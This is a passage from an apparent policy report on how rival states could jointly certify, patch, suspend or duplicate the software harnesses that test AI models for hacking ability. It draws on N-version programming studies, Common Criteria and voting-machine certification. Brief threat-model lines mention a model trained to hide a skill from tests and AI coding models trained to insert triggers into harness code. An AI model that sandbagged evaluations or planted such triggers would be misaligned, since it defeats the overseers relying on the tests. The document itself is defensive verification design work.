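- The old and new tools give the same scores to a secret batch of stored answers, apart from any answers that set off the flaw.
- Both states sign a new manifest with a higher serial number.

Certification of voting machines in the United States also has a lighter procedure for small changes. Under such a procedure, several changes that each look harmless can combine to cause harm. Ten repairs of 500 lines each would total 5,000 lines, a tenth of the harness's own code. The states could therefore require reviewers to examine all the year's changes together at each renewal, and limit fast-track changes between renewals.

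A state could also exploit urgency to plant a trigger. It could report a genuine flaw and offer a repair that contained the trigger, knowing that its rival had only days to examine it. The other state should therefore write the repair, or each state should write one and explain any difference in how the two repairs behave.

The states can regrade the stored answers from the flawed version if the flaw affects only the scoring, and repeat the test if it affects anything else. Terminal-Bench's version numbers are based on the same principle.

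### Who may suspend the approval

Even a fast repair takes days, and a test may be due in the meantime, so somebody needs the power to suspend the tool at once. Requiring both states to agree would be dangerous, because a state that was exploiting the flaw could refuse. But if either state could suspend the tool without giving a reason, a host that expected a bad result could do so just before every test.

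A workable rule would let either state suspend the approval alone, but only for a limited time and on specific evidence:

1. The state that suspends the tool names the component and provides enough detail for others to reproduce the flaw.
2. The suspension ends after 14 days unless the other state accepts the evidence or a neutral technical panel confirms it.
3. If the flaw is real, the states repair it by the fast track or, for a larger change, by full recertification.
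4. The test takes place as soon as an approved tool is available. A suspension postpones the host's duty to be tested but does not cancel it.

The parties also need a rule on whether the host may release its model while the tool is suspended. If it may, it gains from every suspension, but if it must wait, the monitoring party can delay a rival's product by making doubtful claims. In the invented agreement, the states could allow release during a suspension only with the extra safeguards that a model above the threshold would need. The host would then gain little from a false alarm, and the monitoring party could not block the release entirely.

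Under the IAEA's rules this conflict hardly arises, because the agency controls the equipment and the operator has no say in how it is patched. An international inspectorate for AI could hold the same power to suspend a tool. It would need engineers who could judge a reported flaw within days, and neither state would want them to rely on its rival to do so. The host would still need the right to switch off a tool that was leaking its model weights, without waiting for anyone's approval.

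## Giving each state its own tool

Two states that argue over who may patch or suspend a shared tool could stop sharing one. Each would write its own harness to the same specification and maintain it on its own schedule. The monitoring party could then rely on code that its own engineers wrote, much as inspectors under START brought their own neutron detectors. The states can separate their tools to different degrees:

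| Arrangement | What the states share | What a difference in results may reveal | What goes unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate machines running identical code | Specification, tasks and harness | Tampering with one machine, or a hardware fault | Any flaw or trigger in the harness |
| Separate implementations of one test | Specification and tasks | A bug or trigger in one harness | Unclear rules, faulty tasks, and mistakes that both teams made |
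| Separately designed tests | Only the aim, such as measuring hacking skill | Faulty or badly chosen tasks | A model trained to hide the skill from any test |

Separately designed tests check the most, but their results are hard to compare. If a model solves 17% of the host's tasks and 24% of the monitoring party's, both figures may be right, because one set may be harder. If the two parties instead write their own implementations of the same test, both should mark every answer the same way, so any difference needs an explanation.

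This works only if the states run the model once and both harnesses mark the same answers. Suppose again that the host's model has a 21% chance of solving each of the 500 hacking tasks, so a run scores below the threshold of 100 about 27% of the time. If two flawless harnesses each ran the model separately, chance alone would put their scores on opposite sides of the threshold in about 39% of tests (2 × 0.27 × 0.73).

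### Programmers who make the same mistakes

Software engineers have long used separate implementations to catch errors. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the output that most versions produce. The method works best if the versions fail independently, meaning that one version's failure on an input does not make another's more likely.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and counted a failure whenever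 any of a program's 241 outputs for an input differed from those of a carefully tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once.

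The common faults that Knight and Leveson first analysed all involved programs from both universities, so shared teaching does not explain them. Knight and Leveson attributed them to hard parts of the problem rather than to the specification. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact mathematics but can give a different answer after rounding. Two teams each writing a harness could similarly both overlook a correct answer in an unusual format.

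Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped devise the method, and some of his former students blamed the result on poor development and testing. They pointed to their own experiment at UCLA, in which identical faults were rare. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA team had not tested for independence, and that two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They added that UCLA's 64-page specification had prescribed the algorithms, which left the programs little room to differ. In *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a group led by David Eckhardt of NASA tested 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the assumption that the programs failed independently.

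As the UCLA specification suggests, a detailed specification prevents disputes about scoring but also makes the two states' harnesses more alike. The states can reduce this problem by specifying exactly which answers count as correct and letting each team decide how to check them.

Extra versions reduced failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Single programs failed on about 700 inputs per million on average, and majority votes among three programs failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the votes would have failed on about one.

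### Programs written by AI

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI. They gave the 1986 specification to 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry tests. Of these, 27 never failed on the million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected by chance.

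The other 21 programs form 210 pairs, and in 121 of those pairs both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Using different agents helped little, since both programs failed on exactly the same inputs in 87 of the 158 pairs from different agents. Many of the programs made the same geometrical mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they used the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest one that contains them. Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three.

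Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested 12 mostly small or older models on 224 programming problems. Taking a majority vote among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that would be expected if the programs failed independently. The figure was 27% when the same model wrote all three. Asking for an unconventional solution made little difference. Stronger models' failures were less like those of other models, so shared failures may become less of a problem as models improve. Two states that use AI to write their harnesses should at least use different models, though models from different companies may have learned from much of the same text.

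### How much a second tool adds

Suppose each tool misses a violation 10% of the time, meaning that it reports a score below the threshold for a model that is really above it. If p is this miss rate and ρ is the correlation between the two tools' misses, then

P(both miss) = p² + ρ · p · (1 − p)

With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, this gives 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%.

| Correlation | Both tools miss the violation | Only one misses it |
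|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% | 18% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 16.2% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 9% |
| 1 (identical misses) | 10% | 0% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 almost doubles the chance that both tools miss the violation. As the last column shows, the tools disagree less often when they share more mistakes, so the states should not take frequent agreement as proof of quality. The states could estimate the correlation by having both tools mark a large set of difficult answers for which the states already know the correct marks.

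The benefit also depends on how the states combine the results. The figures above assume that a report from either tool is enough. If both tools had to report a violation, independent tools would miss 19% of violations, which is worse than using one tool. But the host would have a reason to object to accepting a single report, because that raises the rate of false alarms. If each tool wrongly reports a violation 10% of the time, at least one of two independent tools will do so 19% of the time.

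These calculations concern honest mistakes. A host could also rig its own tool to miss every violation. The monitoring party would then depend on its own tool and miss 10% of violations, no more than if that were the only tool. This protection is the main attraction of separate tools for rivals. It holds even if the tools' errors aren't independent, as long as the host cannot tamper with the monitoring party's tool.

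### Hardware that only its owner has to trust

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft by Cankaya, extends this approach to hardware. It assumes that rival states will not find a chip that both trust. Researchers have hidden malicious functions in a chip by changing only the impurities in its silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Each side therefore uses its own small devices, and passive splitters send the same data to both sides' devices. A splitter can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together, with no electronics, so both sides can inspect it or take it to a laboratory.

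Cankaya's system is meant to check what a data centre's AI chips are used for. Adapted to the hacking tasks, it could work as follows:

1. The monitoring party's device sends a task to the model, and a splitter gives the host's device a copy.
2. The model's replies pass through another splitter, so both devices receive the same text.
3. Each device scores the answers with its own harness. The host's device also checks that its rival kept to the agreed prompts and limits.
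4. The devices compare their pass rates. If these match, the monitoring party's device sends the number out through a relay that the host controls. The relay turns the light into an electrical signal and back, and sends it at a fixed time, which removes signals hidden in the light or the timing.
5. A splitter returns a copy of the relay's output to the monitoring party's device, which checks that the host has not changed the number.

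For rechecking past computations, Cankaya recommends three sets of equipment, one trusted by each side and one by a third party. A small trusted device would also direct a powerful AI machine that nobody has to trust. The device would give the machine the recorded inputs but not the recorded answer, so the machine could not copy it. As with any replay, this check would miss tampering built into both this machine and the original.

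| Part of the work | With separate tools |
|---|---|
| Joint code review and matching builds | No longer essential, since each state can review and build its own harness |
| A scoring machine that both trust | No longer needed |
| Specification and tasks | Still needed, and errors in them affect both tools |
| Splitters, one-way links and enclosures | Both sides must inspect them |
| Guards and radio checks | Still needed, to stop data from bypassing the splitters |
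| Proof that the host is testing the right model | Still needed, because both devices may receive a weaker model's answers |

Nobody has yet shown that the full system withstands a hostile state. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the engineering firm Amodo describes a pilot it is building on a rack of Nvidia chips, with devices that copy network traffic and software that rechecks the computations. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration of their traffic-hashing device to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes another design in which neither side has to trust the other's hardware, so the idea does not depend on one set of components.

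### A rival's device and a second place to leak

The host has to certify two tools, its own and its rival's. It may not need to read the rival's source code, because it can block all output except the agreed number. But it must still be sure that the rival's device has no hidden transmitter and cannot send harmful commands to the machines that run the model. If the rival keeps its source code secret, the host has to rely entirely on these physical controls.

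Secrets can now leak from either device, because the monitoring party's device receives the model's answers and the host's device receives the secret tasks. The monitoring party cannot prevent the host from reading the tasks on the host's device, so it should use each task only once. It can protect the answer key for longer by giving the host a hash of the answer key before the test and the answer key itself only after both devices have stored the model's answers.

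A corrupt device could also leak information by giving a wrong result on purpose, because the alarm raised by the disagreement would send one bit to the device's owner. Cankaya therefore suggests an agreed limit on such faults and an investigation of any device that exceeds it. The list of disputed tasks could carry far more than one bit, so it should stay in the host's building.

### When the two tools disagree

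Suppose the monitoring party's harness reports 103 solved tasks and the host's reports 98. The two harnesses marked seven answers differently, six of which passed only with the monitoring party's harness and one only with the host's. Cankaya points out that a mismatch may come from cheating, a random hardware error or software that misjudged an unusual case. The check is of little use if the host can dismiss every mismatch as a malfunction, but the agreement will soon collapse if the monitoring party treats every mismatch as cheating.

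The states could first score the seven stored answers again on spare devices, which would reveal most random errors. If the difference remains, engineers from both sides could examine those answers in the host's building. If the cause is an unclear rule, the states would have to change the specification and score all 500 answers again. A faulty harness would need repair, and its owner would have to explain the fault.

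Until the states settle the dispute, they need a default. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway signalling system that turned the lights red if its two programs disagreed. The states could likewise require the extra safeguards that apply when a tool is suspended. The monitoring party might then gain by causing a disagreement, so the requirement should expire unless that party's engineers can show which answers the host's harness marked incorrectly.

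### What a second harness now costs

N versions of a program used to cost around N times as much as one, as Shape of Code notes, which largely confined the method to safety-critical systems. AI has made writing programs much cheaper. The students in the 1986 experiment each spent an average of about six eight-hour days on programs of 327 to 1,004 lines. Ron and colleagues used coding agents instead, and 69 attempts produced 48 programs good enough to enter the experiment. A harness is much larger than the missile program, but if AI use cost 15 cents a line, a second harness of 50,000 lines would cost only $7,500, plus the engineers' time.

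The monitoring party's AI should write its harness from the specification and never see the host's code. If it translated the host's harness into another programming language, it might copy the mistakes and triggers too, so the result would not be an independent implementation. The monitoring party also shouldn't use the host's AI models for this, because the host could train them to insert triggers into the code they write.

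Reviewing the new harness would take far more work than generating it. At the rate assumed for the joint review, having two people read every line takes 250 person-days. Each state could review its own harness with less suspicion than a rival's, but it would still have to check for errors.

The two harnesses also need different outside components. If both use h11 to read the model's answers, a flaw in it could corrupt both scores. At the same assumed price, writing new versions of all 400 components, or 8 million lines, would cost about $1.2 million in AI use, but the new code would not have had the years of use that exposed many flaws in the old code. The monitoring party would do better to leave out most components and rewrite only the few that handle the model's answers or the score.

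## Getting one country's certificate accepted by another

Whether two states share a harness or each write their own, someone has to examine a lot of code. Governments that buy ordinary security products avoid repeating such work by accepting one another's certificates. Most of these certificates follow Common Criteria, an international standard for examining products and reporting the findings. ISO (2026) published the latest edition of the standard's first part in May.

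### One product's path

In March 2018 a Spanish laboratory finished evaluating a program that watches how other programs behave and classifies them. Its maker was Panda Security, a company in Bilbao. The certification report, which sec-certs lists in its collection of such documents, shows how the roles are divided:

1. A *protection profile* sets out standard requirements for a whole type of product, such as firewalls. Panda did not use one.
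2. The maker writes a *security target*, which lists the threats the product resists, the conditions in which it will run and the functions that evaluators should check. Without a protection profile, Panda could choose its own claims.
3. A licensed laboratory tests the product against the security target. Applus Laboratories did this for Panda, which sponsored the evaluation, and gave a verdict of "pass".
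4. A national certification body reviews the laboratory's work. Spain's belongs to the country's intelligence service.
5. The body issues a certificate for that version of the product at a stated *evaluation assurance level* (EAL). Panda's was EAL2, with an added check on how the company corrects flaws.

The level shows how hard the evaluators looked, not how secure the product is:

| Level | What the evaluators do |
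|---|---|
| EAL1 | Test the product against its description |
| EAL2 | Also study an outline of the design and try simple attacks |
| EAL3 | Also check the developer's testing more thoroughly, and the security of its workplace |
| EAL4 | Also examine source code, at least a sample, and try harder attacks |
| EAL5 and EAL6 | Also check a more rigorous description of the design, and try attacks that need more skill and time |
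| EAL7 | Also check a mathematical model of the design |

Most commercial products for businesses have certificates between EAL2 and EAL4, according to TrustAtlas' *Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408)*.

### What the members accept

The countries that accept these certificates belong to the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement. The Common Criteria Portal's *Members of the CCRA* listed 36 of them in September 2026, shortly before a signing ceremony for new members. Eighteen, including the United States, Germany, India, Japan and Singapore, issue certificates. The other 18, including the United Kingdom, Israel and Pakistan, only accept them. Before a country may issue certificates, experts from countries that already do so watch its certification body at work, and return for periodic checks.

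Britain stopped issuing certificates in 2019. According to the Common Criteria Portal's *News and Events*, it stopped because evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant to security and few British developers wanted certificates.

Members used to recognise certificates up to EAL4. In 2014 they lowered the limit to EAL2, but kept it at EAL4 for products that meet a *collaborative protection profile*, which an international group has written under the arrangement's rules. The Common Criteria Portal's *Certified Products* explains that other members should treat a higher certificate without such a profile as a lower-level one. If a harness had an EAL4 certificate but no collaborative profile, other members would have to recognise only the EAL2 part, which doesn't require anyone to read the source code.

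A member may also refuse a certificate if the product would protect classified information. A government could easily claim that a harness running alongside its most advanced AI model does this, so even allies would not have to accept each other's harness certificates.

Recognition of a certificate doesn't guarantee the product a place on a buyer's list. *One Year of EUCC*, by the evaluation company atsec, reports more than 238 evaluations completed by atsec under the Swedish, German and Italian schemes. The American certification body's list of approved products includes 52 of the products evaluated, though some makers may never have applied.

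China and Russia are not members of the arrangement. Both have adopted the text of Common Criteria as a national standard but certify products under their own rules. The arrangement does not cover evaluations by Chinese laboratories, but Chinese companies can get certificates from members. Spain's certification body, for example, has certified several Huawei products.

Membership would not remove the main objection China and the United States have to each other's certificates. The certification bodies of Spain, Canada and the United States all belong to intelligence or defence organisations. The American body's address is Fort Meade, the headquarters of the NSA, which many cryptographers suspect of planting the backdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG. China would be very unlikely to let that body certify software that runs beside the weights of Chinese models, and the United States would object to a Chinese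 equivalent for the same reason.

### The European Union's own scheme

The European Union has gone further than mutual recognition by replacing its members' national schemes with a common one, the EUCC. The EUCC opened in February 2025, and since March 2026 the old schemes can no longer issue new certificates. Certification remains voluntary. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) sets out the rules. The Commission amended it in December 2025, partly to change how certificates stay valid when products change.

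The EUCC has two levels, "substantial" and "high", based on the vulnerability analysis. Common Criteria grades this analysis from 1 to 5 by the strength of the attacker that the product should resist. Grades 1 and 2 count as substantial, and 3 to 5 as high. Makers may not certify their own products. A certificate normally lasts at most five years, and every copy sold under it must be strictly identical to the one evaluated. Peers assess the bodies that issue "high" certificates at least every five years, normally on site.

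If a certified product may have a flaw, its maker has to analyse the effect and propose a remedy, and the certification body then reviews the certificate. The body can suspend the certificate for up to 42 days, or up to a year with permission, but the certificate stays valid during the suspension. This rule would be dangerous for a harness, because a host could insist on running a test with a tool that both states knew to be faulty.

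Countries outside the EU can join through an agreement, but they need a certification authority independent of the organisations it supervises. For "high" certificates, they must also accept a form of peer assessment, so a state that wanted to shield its evaluators from foreign inspection would not qualify.

EU countries have trouble applying even a shared set of rules in the same way. European Accreditation, the association of bodies that check laboratories' competence, held a workshop in April 2026 because its members still disagreed about how to accredit laboratories for the EUCC. Rival countries with different legal systems will probably have more trouble.

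### Two flaws in certified chips

In 2017 researchers led by Masaryk University in the Czech Republic found a serious flaw, known as ROCA, in a software library by the German chip maker Infineon. The library was part of chips with certificates at EAL5 and above. It generated keys for RSA, an encryption method that depends on multiplying two large secret prime numbers. To save time, it chose primes of the form

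p = k · M + (65537ᵃ mod M)

where M is a fixed product of small primes, and k and a vary. This leaves far fewer possible primes than a random choice would, so an attacker who has only the public key can find the secret ones. The researchers estimated the cost at $40 to $80 for a 1,024-bit key and $20,000 to $40,000 for a 2,048-bit key. Estonia had to suspend the certificates on roughly 750,000 identity cards.

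The second flaw, EUCLEAK, was in another part of Infineon's library. In 2024 Thomas Roche of the French company NinjaLab showed that the time taken by one step in making a digital signature varied slightly with secret numbers. With equipment costing about $11,000 and a few minutes near an opened device, an attacker could record the chip's electromagnetic signals and later work out its key. Roche demonstrated this on a YubiKey, a small device for logging in securely. He estimated that the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the highest levels.

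If each of those 80 evaluations had had an independent 10% chance of finding the flaw, the chance of all of them missing it would have been 0.9⁸⁰, or about 1 in 4,600. It is more likely that the evaluators shared a blind spot, since they used similar methods and a laboratory can often reuse the results of an earlier evaluation, as the EUCC allows. Similarly, if a hundred countries recognise one certificate, the software has still been evaluated only once.

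The team that found ROCA also blamed secrecy. Infineon's method was not public, and Common Criteria can reward this, because evaluators rate an attack by adding points for everything the attacker needs. An attack that needs 25 points or more doesn't count against a product even at grade 5. The following examples use the standard's general points table and assume ordinary equipment and unlimited access, which add nothing:

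| Attack | Time | Several experts | Secret design knowledge | Total | Passes grade 5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes two months, with public source code | 7 | 8 | 0 | 15 | No |
| The same attack, with closely guarded code | 7 | 8 | 11 | 26 | Yes |
| Takes seven months, with public source code | 19 | 8 | 0 | 27 | Yes |

In the second row, the product still has the flaw but passes because its maker hid the code. In the third, the product passes because few criminals would spend seven months on an attack, though a state would.

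### Who pays the laboratory

The maker usually chooses and pays the laboratory, as makers of American voting machines do. The late Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, argued that makers therefore look for the most lenient laboratory.

These companies can be linked by ownership as well as by contract. Combitech's *Current certifications* lists a product for passing information between networks, which the Swedish arms company Saab makes and sponsors. The evaluator is Combitech's own laboratory, and Saab owns Combitech. atsec's certification body has likewise approved two of atsec's laboratories. Accreditation rules require such companies to keep their evaluators and certifiers impartial. That may satisfy a commercial buyer, but a monitoring party would see the host's employees checking the host's work.

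Defenders of the system reply that a certification body reviews every laboratory report, and that a careless laboratory can lose its licence and all its customers. Makers also give laboratories designs and source code that they would never publish, and correct many flaws before they receive a certificate. It took specialists to find both Infineon flaws, and Roche himself said that using an affected YubiKey was still safer than not using one. Certifiers don't promise perfection. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends certified products because they reduce risk, but gives no warranty for them.

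These are good reasons for a company to prefer a certified firewall. They are less persuasive for a harness, because the safeguards the defenders cite work against careless laboratories, whereas a state could pressure both the laboratory and the certification body. The states could at least remove the financial pressure on evaluators by paying them equally from a common fund, whatever the verdict.

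### A protection profile for a harness

A protection profile would still be useful, because it would turn the two states' specification into requirements that any laboratory could check. In the invented agreement on hacking tasks, it could contain:

| Part of the profile | Content for the harness |
|---|---|
| Product under evaluation | The harness core, grader, settings and compartments, identified by the hash of the manifest |
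| Threats | The host lowers the score; the monitoring party hides secrets in the result; either side plants a trigger |
| Assumptions | Both states guard the scoring machine; neither trusts the other's administrators |
| Security functions | Start only with both signatures; mark answers by the agreed rule; release only a rounded pass rate at a fixed time |
| Evaluation work | Read all of the core's source code, reproduce the build, test with changed clocks and machine names, and try to break out of each compartment |

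The profile's assumptions need the most care, because evaluators don't test them. Profiles for network equipment have included the assumptions that administrators are trustworthy and that the building protects the device. In an AI test, the host employs the administrators and owns the building, so a harness certified under those assumptions would have no proven defence against the host, its most likely attacker. The profile should also drop the 25-point limit and require the states to repair or block any attack that a government could carry out.

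A harness profile could be written in the same way as the collaborative profile for network devices. The latest version of that profile comes from a group with members from industry, government agencies, laboratories and universities (ND iTC, 2025). For a harness profile, the group would need to include engineers from both rivals, and each state should have a veto over the profile's assumptions.

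The profile could not cover the quality of the 500 tasks, because Common Criteria has no method for judging whether a test measures hacking ability well.

### Nobody accredits the evaluators yet

Standards bodies have begun to adapt Common Criteria to products that contain AI, but not to the tools that test AI. ISO is drafting a standard, ISO/IEC 26160, with AI-specific notes for evaluators and possible new security requirements. A second project adapts the points system to attacks on deep learning and has the support of eight national standards bodies, according to ICCC's *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology* (2026), a talk at the Common Criteria conference. At the same conference, French officials proposed a way to evaluate products that contain AI, and a French laboratory proposed a general protection profile for AI systems. This work could help evaluators assess a testing agent, since the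 agent is itself an AI product.

No AI safety institute or standards body appears to have accredited a harness for testing dangerous abilities, or the people who run one. AISI publishes Inspect, a widely used open-source harness, but publishing a tool does not certify it. The closest accreditation is for organisations that audit how a company manages its AI. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets the requirements for these organisations. An accredited auditor can confirm that a company has a procedure for testing its models without knowing whether the test software counts solved tasks correctly.

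Two states that wanted an accredited laboratory would therefore also have to create the accreditation. They could start by putting the laboratory through Brotz's blind trials, with both states planting the flaws. They could judge the laboratory better by its results in these trials than by its licence to evaluate firewalls.

### A laboratory both rivals could accept

An obvious option is to use a laboratory in a third country. For the United States and China, candidates among the countries that issue certificates might include Singapore and Malaysia, which have working relations with both. But a small laboratory that held both states' secrets would be a target for each state's intelligence services. Its engineers would also need to find flaws that a major power had worked hard to hide, which few laboratories have had to prove they can do.

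Reuters reported in 2017 that several Western technology companies had let laboratories working for the Russian authorities review their source code so that they could sell their products in Russia. The reviews took place in secure rooms from which the reviewers could not remove the code. Symantec, an American security company, refused one review because it doubted that the laboratory was independent of the Russian government. This objection would not apply to an AI agreement, because each state wants the other's experts to review the code on behalf of their own government.

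Two states could use joint teams instead of mutual recognition. Each state sends evaluators from its own laboratory. The evaluators work from the same protection profile, show each other their findings, and report separately to their own governments. The certificate is valid only if both governments sign it. Neither state has to trust the other's verdict, so they don't need peer assessment, a neutral laboratory or a rule about who pays.

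Mutual recognition would save two rival states little work. It works well for 36 countries and thousands of products because each country can skip most of the evaluations. Two states with only one test harness to certify could skip only the evaluation that each most wants to do itself.

Recognition becomes useful again if more states join the agreement. Suppose 20 states rely on the test, and each has two people read every line of the harness's own code. At 250 person-days per state, that would take 5,000 person-days. If 18 of the states instead accepted a certificate signed by the other two, which are rivals, the total would fall to 500. The 18 would have more reason to trust this certificate than an ordinary one, because each signatory had looked for the other's tricks. But the two rivals might still agree to overlook something that suited both, such as a weakness that let either of them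 read the other 18 states' results. To guard against this, the 18 could send a few evaluators of their own to the joint team, or give the job of certification to a common secretariat, as the test-ban treaty's members do for monitoring stations.

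## What certification missed in voting machines

American voting machines have long been certified, but the certificates often proved little. A voting machine turns secret votes into a public result that opposing parties have to accept, much as an evaluation tool turns secret tasks into a pass rate that rival states have to accept. The people who look after either system may gain from a false result. Unlike political parties within a country, rival states have no shared courts or police.

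### Laboratories that worked in private

The first national standards for voting systems date from 1990. The original plan was for NIST to help accredit the laboratories that tested machines against them, but the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Voluntary Voting System Guidelines* (2005) reports that this did not happen. From 1994, the National Association of State Election Directors ran the testing programme instead, without federal money. Manufacturers chose and paid the laboratories. The laboratories kept their test methods secret, and nobody told the public when a machine failed a test.

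After the disputed presidential election of 2000, Congress authorised $3.86 billion, mostly to help states replace old equipment, and created the Election Assistance Commission to certify voting systems. The commission did not adopt its own standards until December 2005, so most states bought machines that had passed under the old programme.

Ciber, one of the old programme's laboratories, had tested the software in an estimated 70% or more of the machines used in the November 2006 election. In the summer of 2006, Ciber and two other laboratories applied to the commission for interim accreditation. *Approval to Terminate the Review of CIBER's application* (Wilkey, 2007) reports that the other two received it in August, while an assessor found serious deficiencies at Ciber. In September the commission told Ciber to develop its own standard tests, stop relying on test plans that makers suggested,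 and ensure that it carried out every required test. The New York Times did not report the problem until January 2007, two months after the election (Drew, 2007, *U.S. Bars Lab from Testing Electronic Voting*).

Burstein and Hall (2007) argued that secret test plans protect only laboratories with lax procedures. A reply in Roll Call, *The Facts About Voting System Test Labs* (2007), disputed some of their facts and noted that the commission was still reviewing Ciber's application. The commission ended that review in June because Ciber had not reported the departure of key staff. By then Ciber had registered for the regular programme, through which it gained accreditation in October 2008.

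New York's election board found that a voting machine could pass certification without meeting the standards. Its co-chair, Douglas Kellner, described the case at a May 2007 hearing, recorded in the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Certification and Testing of Electronic Voting Systems* (2007). ES&S, a large voting machine maker, had asked New York to waive a source code requirement, arguing that the older standards contained the same requirement and its system had passed anyway. Kellner found that Ciber, the testing lab, had never tested for it and had not mentioned this in its report.

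### The reviews in California and Ohio

In 2007, California and Ohio asked outside experts to examine voting machines that were already certified. California's review covered systems from Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia. University teams read source code, studied documents and attacked the machines. For *Source Code Review of the Sequoia Voting System*, Blaze, Cordero and colleagues (2007) worked in a locked room with a safe for the code. Ohio's study cost $1.9 million, according to Government Technology, and covered ES&S, Hart and Premier, the new name for Diebold's voting business. Ohio published the results in Brunner's *Project EVEREST* (2007), and Aviv, Cerný and colleagues described one university team's work in *Security Evaluation of ES&S Voting Machines and Election Management System*.

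| Systems | Reviewers | Access | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequoia, in California | Eight computer scientists | More than 800,000 lines of source code, but little time with the machines | Six weeks with the code | Blaze and colleagues |
| ES&S, in Ohio | Seven computer scientists | Nearly 670,000 lines of source code, and the machines | Ten weeks | Aviv and colleagues |
| All three in Ohio | MicroSolved, a security company | The machines, but no source code | Up to nine weeks | Brunner |

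Every team found serious flaws. None of Sequoia's software mechanisms for sending results or installing updates had reliable protection against tampering, and the same secret keys apparently protected every machine the company had shipped. Wagner explains in *Report on the California top-to-bottom review* that Sequoia "encrypted" passwords by adding fixed letters to them, and that one of Diebold's passwords was "diebold". In all three Californian systems, one person could infect a single machine with a virus that would spread through the county's central computer to the others. In Ohio, a voter with a handheld computer and a small magnet could erase all the votes and logs on an ES&S touchscreen. The laboratories had also missed ordinary faults, such as Premier's touchscreen erasing votes when its memory card was full.

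California's attack teams made no allowance for guards, seals or other procedures, as Bishop (2007) explains in *Overview of Red Team Reports*. Donetta Davidson, who chaired the Election Assistance Commission, told the House committee that an attacker needs both knowledge of a system and access to it, and that she knew of no machine hacked on election day. Her argument is reasonable for elections, where poll workers and observers from several parties can watch one another, but it would not reassure a monitoring party, because the host has the knowledge, the access and plenty of time.

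The reviewers were also unlikely to find deliberate tricks. Blaze and colleagues estimate that an engineer can inspect about 100 lines of code an hour, the rate assumed earlier for the harness, and that reading all of Sequoia's code would have taken their team more than a year. So they concentrated on the most critical parts, an approach they warn is particularly unlikely to uncover a disguised back door. They also lacked the tools to rebuild the whole system, so they could not confirm that the code they read was the code in the machines.

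On 3 August 2007 California withdrew its approval of the three systems and restored it with stricter conditions, according to the California Secretary of State. Ohio's secretary of state, Jennifer Brunner, recommended removing vote-counting machines from polling places and counting paper ballots centrally.

### Why the certificates had missed so much

| Cause | What happened with voting machines | Equivalent for a harness |
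|---|---|---|
| The requirements left out attacks | Federal rules did not demand the security that was normal in other computer systems | The specification sets the scoring rule but ignores a host that changes the clock |
| Laboratories tested function, not resistance | They worked through a checklist under normal conditions | The harness marks sample answers correctly, but nobody tries to break it |
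| Laboratories skipped tests | Ciber never checked the source code requirement that New York asked about | Evaluators approve a component they have not examined |
| Software changed after certification | In 2003 auditors found uncertified Diebold software in all 17 Californian counties that used its machines | The host installs a new driver before the test |
| Nobody checked the installed software | Officials would have had to take ES&S and Premier machines apart to check them | The states review the source code but never compare hashes on the test machine |

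A more diligent laboratory would have run the missing tests, but it could not have fixed weak requirements or prevented later changes. Those two problems need a better specification and control over what runs on the machine.

A tool for checking hashes helps only if people use it. Hart supplied one, but SysTest, a laboratory that worked on the Ohio study, received a copy that lacked a necessary file and found no evidence that counties ran the check. Ohio also kept no record of which software versions its counties had installed, and one ES&S machine that SysTest examined contained an outdated version. In the invented agreement, the test machine would not start unless its files matched the manifest, so the check would not depend on an official remembering to run it.

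Under the commission's rules, a change is *de minimis* (too minor to need new certification) if it does not materially alter the system's reliability, functions or operation. The maker describes the change to an accredited laboratory. If the laboratory agrees that it is minor, the commission decides whether to accept it. Otherwise the maker has to submit the change for testing. At first only hardware changes could qualify, but since 2019 software changes can too, if they do not alter the vote-counting logic.

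The weak point is that the laboratory judging the change works for the maker. Davidson told the House committee in 2007 that she wanted the commission to collect the fees and assign the laboratories itself, perhaps by lot. Two states could likewise draw lots to choose the evaluators who classify each patch, though both would still have to approve it.

### The current American standard

The Election Assistance Commission adopted the current standard, version 2.0 of the Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG), in February 2021, according to its *Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG) Migration* (2025). States need not follow it unless their own laws require it, and machines certified to older versions keep their certificates. The first system certified to version 2.0, Hart's Verity Vanguard 1.0, received its certificate in July 2025, almost four and a half years later.

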